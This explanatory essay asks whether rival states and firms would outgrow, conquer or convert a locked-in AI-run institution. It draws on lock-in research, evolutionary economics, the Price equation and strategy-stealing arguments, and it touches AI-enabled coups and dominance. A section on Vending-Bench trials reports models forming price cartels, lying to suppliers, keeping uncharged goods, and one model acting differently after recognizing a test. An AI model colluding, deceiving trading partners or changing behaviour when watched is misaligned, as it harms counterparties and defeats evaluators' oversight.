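# Whether competition from rivals would end a locked-in AI institution

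## The scenario and the disagreement about rivals

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any task a person can do, about as well and as cheaply. Governments, firms and agencies depend on people for their essential work, and people age, quarrel, change their minds and die. A locked-in AI institution is an organization that has given this work to AI systems that keep pursuing one fixed set of goals. It would lose most of the usual reasons for changing course. Researchers who study the long-term future disagree about how long such an institution could last, and much of the disagreement is about its rivals. Other states and firms could still change their aims and methods, and they might outgrow it, conquer it or win it over.

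Suppose a state produces a quarter of the world's output. Copies of one AI system run its army, courts and ministries, and the founders have bound every copy to a written charter. Call this the charter state. The charter could contain almost anything, such as a requirement to revere a particular religion or to do whatever a named group of founders would have wanted. The state would be very large by present standards. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. But the rest of the world, if it acted together, would have three times the charter state's output.

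### Why the goals might stay fixed

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). Internal resistance, war and succession problems tend to bring them down. Resistance and succession would be much less of a threat to the charter state. A dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Copies of a loyal AI would not refuse, and the state would not have to find a successor, since software does not age.

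In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky went through the reasons why past rulers could not stop their societies from changing, from ageing to natural disasters. Of these reasons, he judged that technology seemed least likely to remove competition between societies.

The fullest case that an AI institution's goals could stay fixed is *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022 and the research institute Forethought published in 2023. Their argument assumes AI of roughly human level and does not require superintelligence. It does require a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. They expect that, given time and money, people could solve a modest version of the problem that would be enough for this purpose.

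Keeping the AI's goals intact partly requires storing them without errors, which is easy. If five machines hold the same record, and each has an independent 1% chance of corrupting a given bit, the chance that most of them corrupt it is about one in 100,000. That chance falls exponentially as the state adds copies. But error correction protects only against faulty hardware. An AI that runs a ministry has to learn, and learning might change its goals. To guard against this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resets, in which the institution starts an unaltered copy of the original AI before an important decision, briefs it on the case and asks for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a supreme court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

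### Three claims and the case between them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer possibilities have a real chance after it. By this standard, the charter state could have goals that nobody inside it can change and still lock in nothing about the long run, because a neighbour may conquer it next year. The phrase "locked-in AI institution" therefore means an institution whose goals are locked in, however long it lasts.

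Their paper makes three claims, all of which take AGI for granted:

1. People will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future without loss.
2. With enough investment, they will be able to build AI-run institutions that pursue such values competently and faithfully until something external stops them, or until the values themselves call for a halt.
3. With the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, and the means to defend itself, such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

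These claims are about feasibility, and the authors say little about how likely anyone is to try. They call the arguments about storage and fending off disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their motives.

The charter state falls between the second claim and the third. It fits the description of an institution that runs until something external stops it, most obviously a rival, but it does not have most of the world behind it. The paper's argument for extreme duration concerns a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority. (A singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is slightly different, because several powers might form one by agreement without any of them dominating.) A dominant institution can watch everyone else and stop them from building a competitor. It can even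 rely on inferior AI, because it can forbid anything better. The charter state can do none of this beyond its own borders. MacAskill and Moorhouse include a similar condition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they say a global government's constitution might last extremely long "without competition from other states".

All this makes dominance sufficient for an institution to last a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open whether it is also necessary. They find it plausible that the world's values would stabilize without a dominant institution if technology had matured, people no longer aged, and AI systems were equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate goals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes the stricter view that a regime seeking stability would first have to dominate a substantial fraction of the world and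 then eliminate external competition.

MacAskill takes the opposite view. He first assumes a global hegemon to make the idea vivid, then drops that assumption. He argues that a single country could lock itself in at home, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country later became the hegemon or could stably keep a share of global power.

The last possibility is the charter state's, and it depends almost entirely on whether the state can keep its share "stably". Anyone who expects rivals to wear the state down will reply that it could not, and the condition alone gives them no reason to change their minds. MacAskill's reasons for thinking it could are that defending territory may come to take far fewer resources than seizing it, and that AI systems may enforce treaties. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly names strong defensive advantage, strong multilateral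 coordination and world government as the conditions that could stop competitive pressure.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against the idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The book argues that AI systems could keep one ideology in power for as long as civilization lasts, because they can be copied endlessly. Hanson replies that immortality leads to neither a takeover nor stable values.

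Hanson finds it easy to imagine immortals competing without any one of them taking over. Until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. He also points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and, as programmers say, rots. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a power that somehow keeps its values and also imposes them everywhere. Hanson thinks the only scenario that could even remotely produce such a power is "foom", in which a single AI rapidly outstrips everyone else, and he doubts it will happen.

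Hanson seems clearly right about takeover, and nothing in *AGI and Lock-in* contradicts him, since the paper assumes dominance and does not try to derive it from long life. His analogies for values are weaker. A firm's values drift largely because its people are replaced, and programs change because programmers rewrite them for new users. The charter state's founders would have eliminated that turnover and forbidden that rewriting. Hanson's point about software rot is harder to dismiss, because software must be updated to keep fitting the world around it, and each update could change the goals. He also doubts that an AI's values would be in a separate module that these updates could leave unchanged.

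However, if his immortals can compete for ages without any of them taking over, a locked-in AI institution might be one of them and last despite its rivals. MacAskill's later version, in which a country keeps a share of power, describes such a world.

### What "outcompeted" could mean

People who expect rivals to outcompete the charter state may have quite different outcomes in mind. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI would favour ever larger organizations, and that if one country put its whole economy under a single AI, others would find it hard to avoid doing the same. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked what countries compete on, short of war, and what makes the less efficient ones vanish. Dai granted that they would not vanish, but said they would keep falling further behind in resources and bargaining power, until their opinions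 hardly affected how the universe turned out.

This is relative decline, and it need not look like failure from the inside. Suppose the charter state grows by 2% a year and the rest of the world by 3%. After a century the state is seven times richer than it was, but its share of world output has fallen from 25% to about 11%. After five centuries its share is 0.25%. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an AI lead that compounds in this way, and they describe falling behind as essentially permanent.

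If rivals outgrow the state until it holds only a tiny share of a much richer world, how much that matters depends on the state's charter. That share is more than enough to keep one religion honoured inside its borders. But if the charter's purpose was to decide how people settle other star systems, the state has lost nearly all its power to do so, even though no one attacked it.

Destruction differs from decline in that rivals occupy the territory and delete the copies, leaving nobody to pursue the goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recall that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and that the Aztec empire stood for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Decline can make destruction easier. Shulman argued, in an earlier paper that Dai quotes, that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power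 disarm the rest. But somebody would still have to choose to attack and accept the losses, and a growth gap alone doesn't mean anyone will, since rich countries today have not conquered many of the poor ones.

In conversion, the state survives but gives up its charter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who says Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because people in freer societies were so obviously richer and happier. Their paper also gives the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government took them up again. Japan is less clearly a case of conversion. If keeping guns out was a final goal, wanted for its own sake, the fleet converted Japan's rulers. If it was only a means to order at home, they changed only their methods. The charter state could likewise copy a rival's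 missiles to protect its charter, and this would not be conversion unless the charter forbade missiles.

A value-stable AI, one whose final goals stay the same through copying, learning and replacement, would by definition resist the Soviet kind of conversion. But this also means the charter state couldn't save itself by giving up its creed, as a losing human government can. It can change its means as freely as the charter permits, but if that is not enough, it is left with decline or conquest.

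Persistence, the remaining result, means that the state keeps its charter and roughly its share of the world's resources. MacAskill's condition requires this result, which is more than survival. A charter state that had shrunk to a quarter of one percent of world output would still exist, with every copy loyal. Whether rivals had outcompeted it by then depends partly on the definition of "outcompeted", so a prediction that they will do so means little unless it specifies a loss of share, of territory or of the charter itself.

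### Decades or millennia

A prediction that rivals would end the institution also needs a date. Karnofsky reserves "lock-in" for arrangements that hold indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and counts change over decades, centuries or even millennia as instability. By his definition, a charter state that fell after two thousand years would not have been locked in, although it would have far outlived every totalitarian regime on record.

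Two people may agree about the yearly risk that rivals pose to the charter state and still disagree about whether rivals doom it, because they apply different standards for how long it must last. If rivals have a 1% chance of destroying the state in any given year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1,400, and for a million years, about one in 1.4 million.

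Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if AI sped up wars and shifts of power along with thought, humans could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. For a similar reason, Hanson (2025) questions in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* why clock time should matter more than the pace of events.

MacAskill argues that decades in power could turn into millennia. Leaders who have secured ten years use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure another forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such terms add up to more than 10,000 years. The odds have to improve from term to term, since at a steady 95% the chance of completing all ten is only about 60%. However, his example is a one-world government, which has no outside rivals. The charter state's rivals would have the same ten years, and then the same twenty, to try to overtake it.

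## How selection acts on organizations, and what copying changes

Selection is change in a population caused by some members surviving or growing more than others. It has lasting effects when members differ (variation), their successors resemble them (inheritance), and some kinds survive or multiply more than others (unequal survival). None of this requires genes, so economists and historians have long applied the idea to firms and states. People who expect rivals to outgrow the charter state usually have something like it in mind. But ordinary organizations pass on their characteristics very unreliably, whereas an organization of copied AI systems might pass them on almost perfectly.

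### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American who had taken up population genetics in London, published an equation that separates change by selection from change inside the members of a population. Take a population of firms, and let z be the fraction of profit that a firm reinvests. Let w be the firm's growth factor, meaning its size next year divided by its size this year, and let W be the average of w. If every average counts firms in proportion to their present size, then:

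change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

The part with the covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if firms that reinvest more also grow faster. It is zero if reinvestment makes no difference to growth, or if all firms reinvest the same fraction. The other part is the transmission term. Δz is the change within one firm over the year, and E averages these changes, giving more weight to firms that grew. This term includes changes caused by new managers, imitation of a rival and forgetting.

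Suppose a cautious firm reinvests 10% of its profit and an equally large bold firm reinvests 20%. In one year the bold firm grows by 10% and the cautious firm doesn't grow. Selection alone raises the average rate from 15% to about 15.2%. But if a new manager at the bold firm cuts its rate from 20% to 19%, the transmission term subtracts half a point, which is more than selection adds in two years, and the average ends up at 14.7%.

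### Selection in economics

The economist Armen Alchian brought this kind of reasoning into the theory of the firm in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profit, but Alchian argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which action would do so. Firms that make profits still survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where the traffic would soon be without knowing the travellers' reasons. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, because firms copy whatever seems to have worked for successful ones.

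Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built formal models on this idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their models, routines, a firm's settled ways of producing, hiring and investing, take the place of genes. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When they are not, it searches for better routines by tinkering or by imitating other firms. Profitable firms expand and so spread their routines.

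In this picture, firms pass on their practices imperfectly. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template, but much of what its staff know is tacit and hard to copy. A rival imitating the firm from outside doesn't even have the template. Firms also search hardest for better practices when they are in trouble, so much of the change happens within firms, in a direction somebody chose, which in Price's terms is transmission. The charter state could search for better means in the same way, but never for better final goals.

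In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson writes that competition and selection, among empires, towns and firms as well as species, best explain history's overall trends. Hopeful visions of the future tend to rely on design instead, and Hanson distrusts them because the complex structures people would use to restrain competition consistently rot. If he is right, even a carefully designed institution has a transmission term, because it changes over time in ways nobody intended.

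### Why corporations barely evolve

Selection can act on organizations and still be weak. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). In response to a prediction that natural selection would continue as long as resources were limited and several actors competed, he asked how much selection there would be.

Corporations compete, vary, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new companies. But these spin-offs do not resemble their parents very closely, because much of a company's character comes from a few people at the top, who cannot be copied. If a company's descendants are hardly like it after four generations, selection can accumulate over only about that long, and the effects of earlier selection are lost. Cells copy DNA with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation. This accuracy allows time for a gene with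 a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, and then for another gene to arise that depends on it.

Incompetent corporations still go bust, so the surviving ones are more competent than a random sample. Yudkowsky compares this to stars, which are more likely to be visible in the night sky if they burn for a long time but do not pass on their longevity to later stars. On his account, the complicated features of companies come mostly from human intelligence. People supply designs that would take thousands of bits to specify, and bankruptcy adds a few more bits by removing some of those designs.

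One commenter pointed out that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like reproduction, which is Alchian's point about imitation. Another replied that remarkably few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after half a century of advocacy. Both could be right, since imitation can be important even when it is slow.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern asks why some companies are persistently far more efficient than others, yet the best ones do not clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Gwern argues that corporations vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate, because they consist of people. A new division may have none of whatever made its parent successful. Even the parent may fail to reproduce itself over time and grow sluggish as its early staff leave.

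In Gwern's account, selection does provide a slow outer check on planning. Inside, a company is a small planned economy. Managers allocate work by command and judge it by internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which can be quick and detailed but also wrong. Profit and bankruptcy are slower checks, and a large company such as Sears can take decades to fail, but good internal measures can't keep an unprofitable company alive forever. Profit and bankruptcy also carry very little information. A company might make billions of decisions over the years and get back a single bit, bankrupt or not, which doesn't show which decisions were to blame.

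Gwern finds the same two levels in an experiment DeepMind published in 2018, in which AI agents learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each match, an agent learned from points it received for actions such as taking flags. After the matches, an outer process compared 30 agents by whether their teams had won, and replaced the weaker agents with altered versions of the stronger ones. It altered, among other things, the internal rewards that agents learned from.

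That outer process could correct an agent that had been pursuing the wrong goal. The charter state's founders would forbid this kind of correction. A market or a war could still shrink their state, but nobody could use the result to rewrite its goals.

### Firms that could be copied whole

Gwern's explanation applies to companies made up of people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), considers companies in which every worker and manager is an AI. Such a company could copy its best engineer, including all their tacit knowledge, as many times as it could pay to run the copies. It could also copy a team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Managers could be copies of the chief executive. Copies could send what they learned back to a central AI, which would absorb it and send out new copies.

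Patel concludes that AI firms could copy their culture and know-how, which human firms cannot do, and that this makes them capable of evolving. He compares human firms to bacteria, which he says have barely changed in three billion years, and AI firms to the complex cells that gave rise to animals and plants. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

Patel also keeps Gwern's outer check, expecting profit and loss to go on selecting among firms. Easy copying might let firms grow much larger than today's, but he does not think a single firm must absorb the economy, because a firm's internal planning could still drift away from what customers want. He does expect the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing.

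But copying alone would not make these firms evolve, because selection needs variation to act on. Yudkowsky's essay explains this with the example of self-replicating nanodevices. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the devices' building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions. Every working descendant would then carry identical instructions. With hardly any variation, the covariance in Price's equation is close to zero, however fast the devices multiply.

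A firm of exact copies evolves only if someone varies the copies and keeps the better ones. Patel asks whether a firm might run such an evolutionary process on its own departments, giving more capital and computing to those that perform well. The charter state could do the same with its methods. It might run a hundred versions of its procurement office for a year, all with the same charter, and copy the most efficient one into every ministry. Selection would then improve the state's methods without changing its final goals, provided the two can be kept separate.

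### AI agents running businesses today

So far, AI-run organizations exist mainly at small scale. Much of the evidence about them comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final account balance. According to Epoch AI's independent description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to handle stock, pricing and negotiations, and some suppliers are adversarial. Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515.

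Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes four games in which three models ran competing vending machines at the same location. The table compares their average final balances with what the same models made on their own, over six runs each.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
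| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Together, the three models ended with about a fifth less than they had made separately, and GPT-6 Sol, the strongest, lost the most.

The same tests give some idea of how well a line of AI systems preserves its values today. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but its cheaper sibling, GPT-6 Sol, did, and Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A company that switched between the models in either pair would have changed its business ethics, perhaps without meaning to. Using copies of a single model avoids this problem, but only until the company upgrades.

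Simulated results also depend on whether the model treats the simulation as real. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was being tested and recalled the paper behind the test. It suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

Andon Labs moved to real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models devise businesses and try to run them at a profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses without human help. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, including energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising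 that it lost $203 per business. Astra came first with a loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing.

This shows how crude an outer check can be. If Andon Labs had closed the worst performers and copied the best, it would have spread a strategy of doing almost nothing. Over a longer period, a business that never sells anything would presumably lose to one that is learning to sell, but 77 hours was too short to tell the two apart.

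In one of two other trials with human staff, Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, where people made the coffee. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged permits, electricity and hiring competently, but within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, which no longer contained its earlier orders.

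*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Such lapses matter for any institution that is supposed to follow fixed rules. The charter state could reduce them by showing every copy the charter before every decision. Doing the same with the thousands of rulings and precedents that build up as the charter is applied would be harder, and two otherwise identical copies may behave differently if their memories differ.

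AI agents have done better at running simple businesses. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's office. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a vending machine is much simpler to run than a ministry. On more demanding work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

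None of these trials amounts to selection in the full sense, because none has yet included inheritance, the condition that copying would change most. The businesses varied and some did better than others, but the more successful models did not get more copies in the next round. In the competitive vending games, the same three models took part all four times, however much money each had made.

### What faithful copying does to values

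Suppose that the charter state's AI systems are good enough to run it and do keep their goals. In Price's equation, let z stand for some feature of an institution's values, such as how much of its income it spends on honouring the founders' religion. Within the charter state, Δz is zero every year, because no copy revises the charter and every replacement starts with the same one. The transmission term for its values is therefore close to zero. Selection inside the state can't change the average either, because all the copies have the same values.

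The charter state and all its copies and successors form a lineage that cannot adapt its values. Soviet-style conversion would belong to the transmission term, and the charter state has ruled it out. Its values can become rarer or more common in the world only as the state shrinks or grows relative to its rivals.

Selection between lineages, meanwhile, becomes more effective because differences between them last. In reply to Yudkowsky, one commenter argued that his conditions apply to the evolution of complex structures, and that selection can have dramatic results in a single step if a rare type that grows faster already exists. One of the charter state's rivals would therefore only need to have values that allow faster growth and keep them, rather than evolve better values over many generations.

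### How fast a share would fall

The speed of such a change depends on the growth gap, the difference between the yearly growth rates of an institution and its rivals. In the earlier example, the charter state starts with 25% of world output and grows at 2% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%. In the first year its output rises from 25 to 25.5 and everyone else's from 75 to 77.25, so its share falls to about 24.8%. Price's selection term gives the same answer. If z is 1 for output under the charter and 0 for all other output, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 × (−0.01), and dividing by the average growth factor of 1.0275 gives a fall of 0.18 percentage points.

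Over longer periods it is easier to work with odds, the state's output divided by everyone else's. If both sides grow exponentially, then:

odds after t years = starting odds × exp(−gap × t)

A share of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which are 33 times smaller. The natural logarithm of 33 is about 3.5, so the fall from 25% to 1% takes about 350 years at a gap of one percentage point and about 35 years at a gap of ten. The share never reaches zero. Once it is small, each further tenfold drop takes another 230 years at a one-point gap, and the state would take nearly 1,300 years in all to fall to a millionth of world output.

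The state would still grow in absolute terms. Even in the faster case, with rivals growing at 12%, its output would double over the 35 years. But general progress would not necessarily increase its share. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species. The gene does not become more common as a result, because everyone else benefits equally. If the charter state invented a cheap source of energy and all its rivals copied it at once, the world would be richer, but the state's share would not change.

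These figures assume that the gap stays the same for centuries, which has seldom been a safe assumption about human institutions. Suppose instead that a coin toss each decade decided which side grew faster, again by one percentage point. After 350 years the gains and losses would mostly have offset each other, and about two times in three the state would still have between 16% and 38% of world output, compared with 1% under a constant gap. Faithful copying matters so much because it could make an intermittent difference persist. Even then, the gap could change, since a goal that slows growth in one century might be harmless or useful in the next.

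Differences among the rivals would speed up the decline. Suppose that half of the rivals' initial output grows at 2%, like the charter state's, and half at 4%. Their average growth rate still starts at 3%, but it rises to nearly 3.8% after a century because the faster rivals make up a growing share of the total, even if no rival changes its values or methods. The charter state then falls to 1% of world output after about 210 years instead of 350.

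If the charter state instead grew one percentage point faster than everyone else, the same formula gives a rise from 25% to 75% of world output in about 220 years.

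## Whether fixed values are a competitive handicap

In most of these examples, the charter state's share fell because its rivals grew faster. The charter need not cause this difference in growth, because it fixes only the state's final goals. The state can still adapt by copying a rival's methods, from its tax system to its ways of training AI. If it can do everything its rivals can, its goals affect only what it eventually does with the proceeds, and it need not grow more slowly than they do.

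This argument is the strongest reply to people who expect rivals to outcompete a locked-in AI institution. How well it holds up depends on how well the institution can copy its rivals and how much copying its goals permit.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a contest between people and AI systems whose goals people do not share. Suppose the AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, meaning money, territory or power that can later be used for any purpose, an equally large group of people could do something equivalent and gain about as much. People could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long run.

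The name comes from a type of proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, so both would win, which is impossible.

Christiano took the argument about people and AI from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). Taylor considers games in which the players divide a fixed total and each player's share depends on what everyone does, but not on who the player is. Suppose one player faces a coalition of 99 others. If the coalition knows the lone player's policy, meaning the probability that the player chooses each action, each of the 99 can independently follow the same policy. All hundred players are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the coalition 99%.

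This proof doesn't require anyone to change goals, but its guarantee applies only to majorities, and the charter state has only a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world acts as a single coalition, it can secure three quarters of the total, but the state has no matching guarantee of a quarter. Taylor proved this with a game in which each player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Outsiders who know exactly how the majority plays and copy the method perfectly will still get almost nothing, because there are too few of them. Technical standards and currencies work a little like this, since their value depends on how many others use them.

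The state is in a stronger position if its rivals do not combine. With four equal powers acting separately, it could copy the policy of the most successful one, and by symmetry the two could then expect equal shares. Each share might be smaller than the leader's was before, because two states pursuing the same markets interfere with each other.

Taylor also points out that the right action in the real world depends on circumstances such as location. A landlocked state cannot directly copy what a naval power does. It has to work out what the naval power's general approach would imply for a country without a coast, and Taylor leaves open how to do this.

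Copying also takes time, but if growth is steady, a constant delay lowers a state's share once and does not keep eroding it. Suppose the charter state adopts every improvement five years after its rivals and is otherwise their equal. In a world growing at 3% a year, this delay would lower its share from 25% to about 22%. The share would then stay there, because the state would grow as fast as its rivals. The loss would be much larger if AI pushed growth up to 30% a year, when the same delay would leave the state with about 8%.

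### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and several depend on an agent's goals. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. If a state's charter sets the goal of producing as much steel as possible, the founders can measure success by the tonne. They have no such measure if the goal is to do whatever they would have wanted, so the state may have to spend more on supervision. Allies also coordinate more easily around simple goals than complicated ones.

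Other failures arise because people want more than influence, such as to stay alive. If the charter protects a human population, the state has to defend its people against engineered diseases, which a rival made up entirely of machines could ignore. It also has to protect them from manipulation, at least if it relies on their judgment to interpret the charter.

Threats are a further problem. Taylor's proof assumes that the total is fixed, but a war can destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the charter state and an equally strong rival dispute a territory. War would ruin both with a probability of 40%, and each would win with a probability of 30%. The state's charter asks that people practise a certain religion, which the rival would tolerate while suppressing some of its institutions. The state therefore values its own victory at 3, the rival's at 2, and ruin at 0.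 Fighting is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 to the state, and giving way is worth 2. The rival cares only about its own rule, which it values at 3, so fighting is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to it and giving way is worth nothing.

If both sides know all this, the rival can threaten war and the state will give way. The state can't credibly make the same threat, because the rival knows the state would be worse off if it carried the threat out. A charter that placed no value on anything under foreign rule would make the state harder to threaten, but it would also make war more likely if the rival had a similar charter.

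None of these disadvantages comes from having fixed goals. A state that could change its goals, but cared about a vulnerable population, would have the same people to protect. But it could stop caring about them if the burden became too great, whereas the charter state would keep protecting them.

### Expanding first and spending later

Some goals hardly handicap an institution during the competition itself, because it can put off pursuing them. The clearest example comes from discussions of space colonization. In it, two civilizations start to spread through an empty universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. Devoting resources to happiness early on would slow the first civilization's expansion, but it can wait to do that until the competition is over.

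But the first civilization can imitate the second until the race is over. It sends out self-copying probes that spread at top speed, with an instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. The probes must already carry designs for factories, maps of the stars and an AI to manage the journey, so the instruction adds almost no weight. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

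This works because the race has an end. As the universe expands, distant galaxies recede so quickly that probes can only ever reach a limited number of them. If the race went on forever, even a difference of one part in a trillion would eventually decide it. The plan also requires that the probes keep their instruction through many generations of copying, and that the civilization can defend its territory while spending resources on happiness.

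The charter state could follow the same plan on Earth. Suppose its charter requires it to build as many temples as possible, no matter when. If the state can reinvest its money at 3% a year, each temple it puts off for a century lets it build 19 later. Waiting is then the best way to fulfill the charter even without rivals, and it also lets the state grow as fast as a competitor that pursues only growth.

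But the same calculation will favour waiting after the first century, and again after the second, so a state that always followed it would never build a temple. The plan makes sense only if growth eventually slows, for instance because the state runs out of land, energy or useful inventions. The state has to recognize the slowdown and be confident that a rival still investing in weapons won't take advantage when it starts to build.

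An institution may also go wrong by spending too early. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners, counting later dividends for less. Such firms almost surely fail in a finite time, while firms following some other rules have a chance of lasting forever. This may be because a firm that pays out everything above a fixed reserve will sooner or later have a run of losses that the reserve cannot cover. Dutta and Radner conclude that, after long enough, nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize this value for their owners.

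The charter state faces a similar choice. A perfectly loyal AI would follow the policy that best fulfils the charter, even if that policy carried a real risk of destroying the state. Rivals that care more about survival would then tend to outlast it, unless the charter gives the distant future enough weight that the most loyal policy is also the cautious one.

### What markets select for

Economists have studied which traits let someone keep a share of wealth in competition with others. They set out to test the market selection hypothesis, which extends Alchian's argument about firms to investors. Under this hypothesis, investors who forecast well should take money from those who forecast badly, until the bad forecasters have nothing left to invest.

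In an early model by Blume and Easley, all investors save at the same rate. Wealth then goes to those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, so an accurate forecaster with a different attitude to risk can lose. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save. Among equally patient investors, those who forecast inaccurately then lost everything in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalized the result and let investors differ in patience.

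Patience here means an agent's discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.99 counts consumption next year as worth 99% of the same consumption now. The results assume complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out in any circumstance they choose, such as a drought or a rival's bankruptcy. They also assume that total resources stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each agent a survival index for the case in which the same odds apply in every period:

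survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far an agent's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by the probability the agent believes. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any agent whose index is lower than another agent's vanishes, meaning its consumption approaches zero.

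Suppose agents bet each year on a fair coin toss, and one believes that the probability of heads is 60%. The relative entropy of this belief is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. The table gives the index for this agent and two others.

| Agent | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
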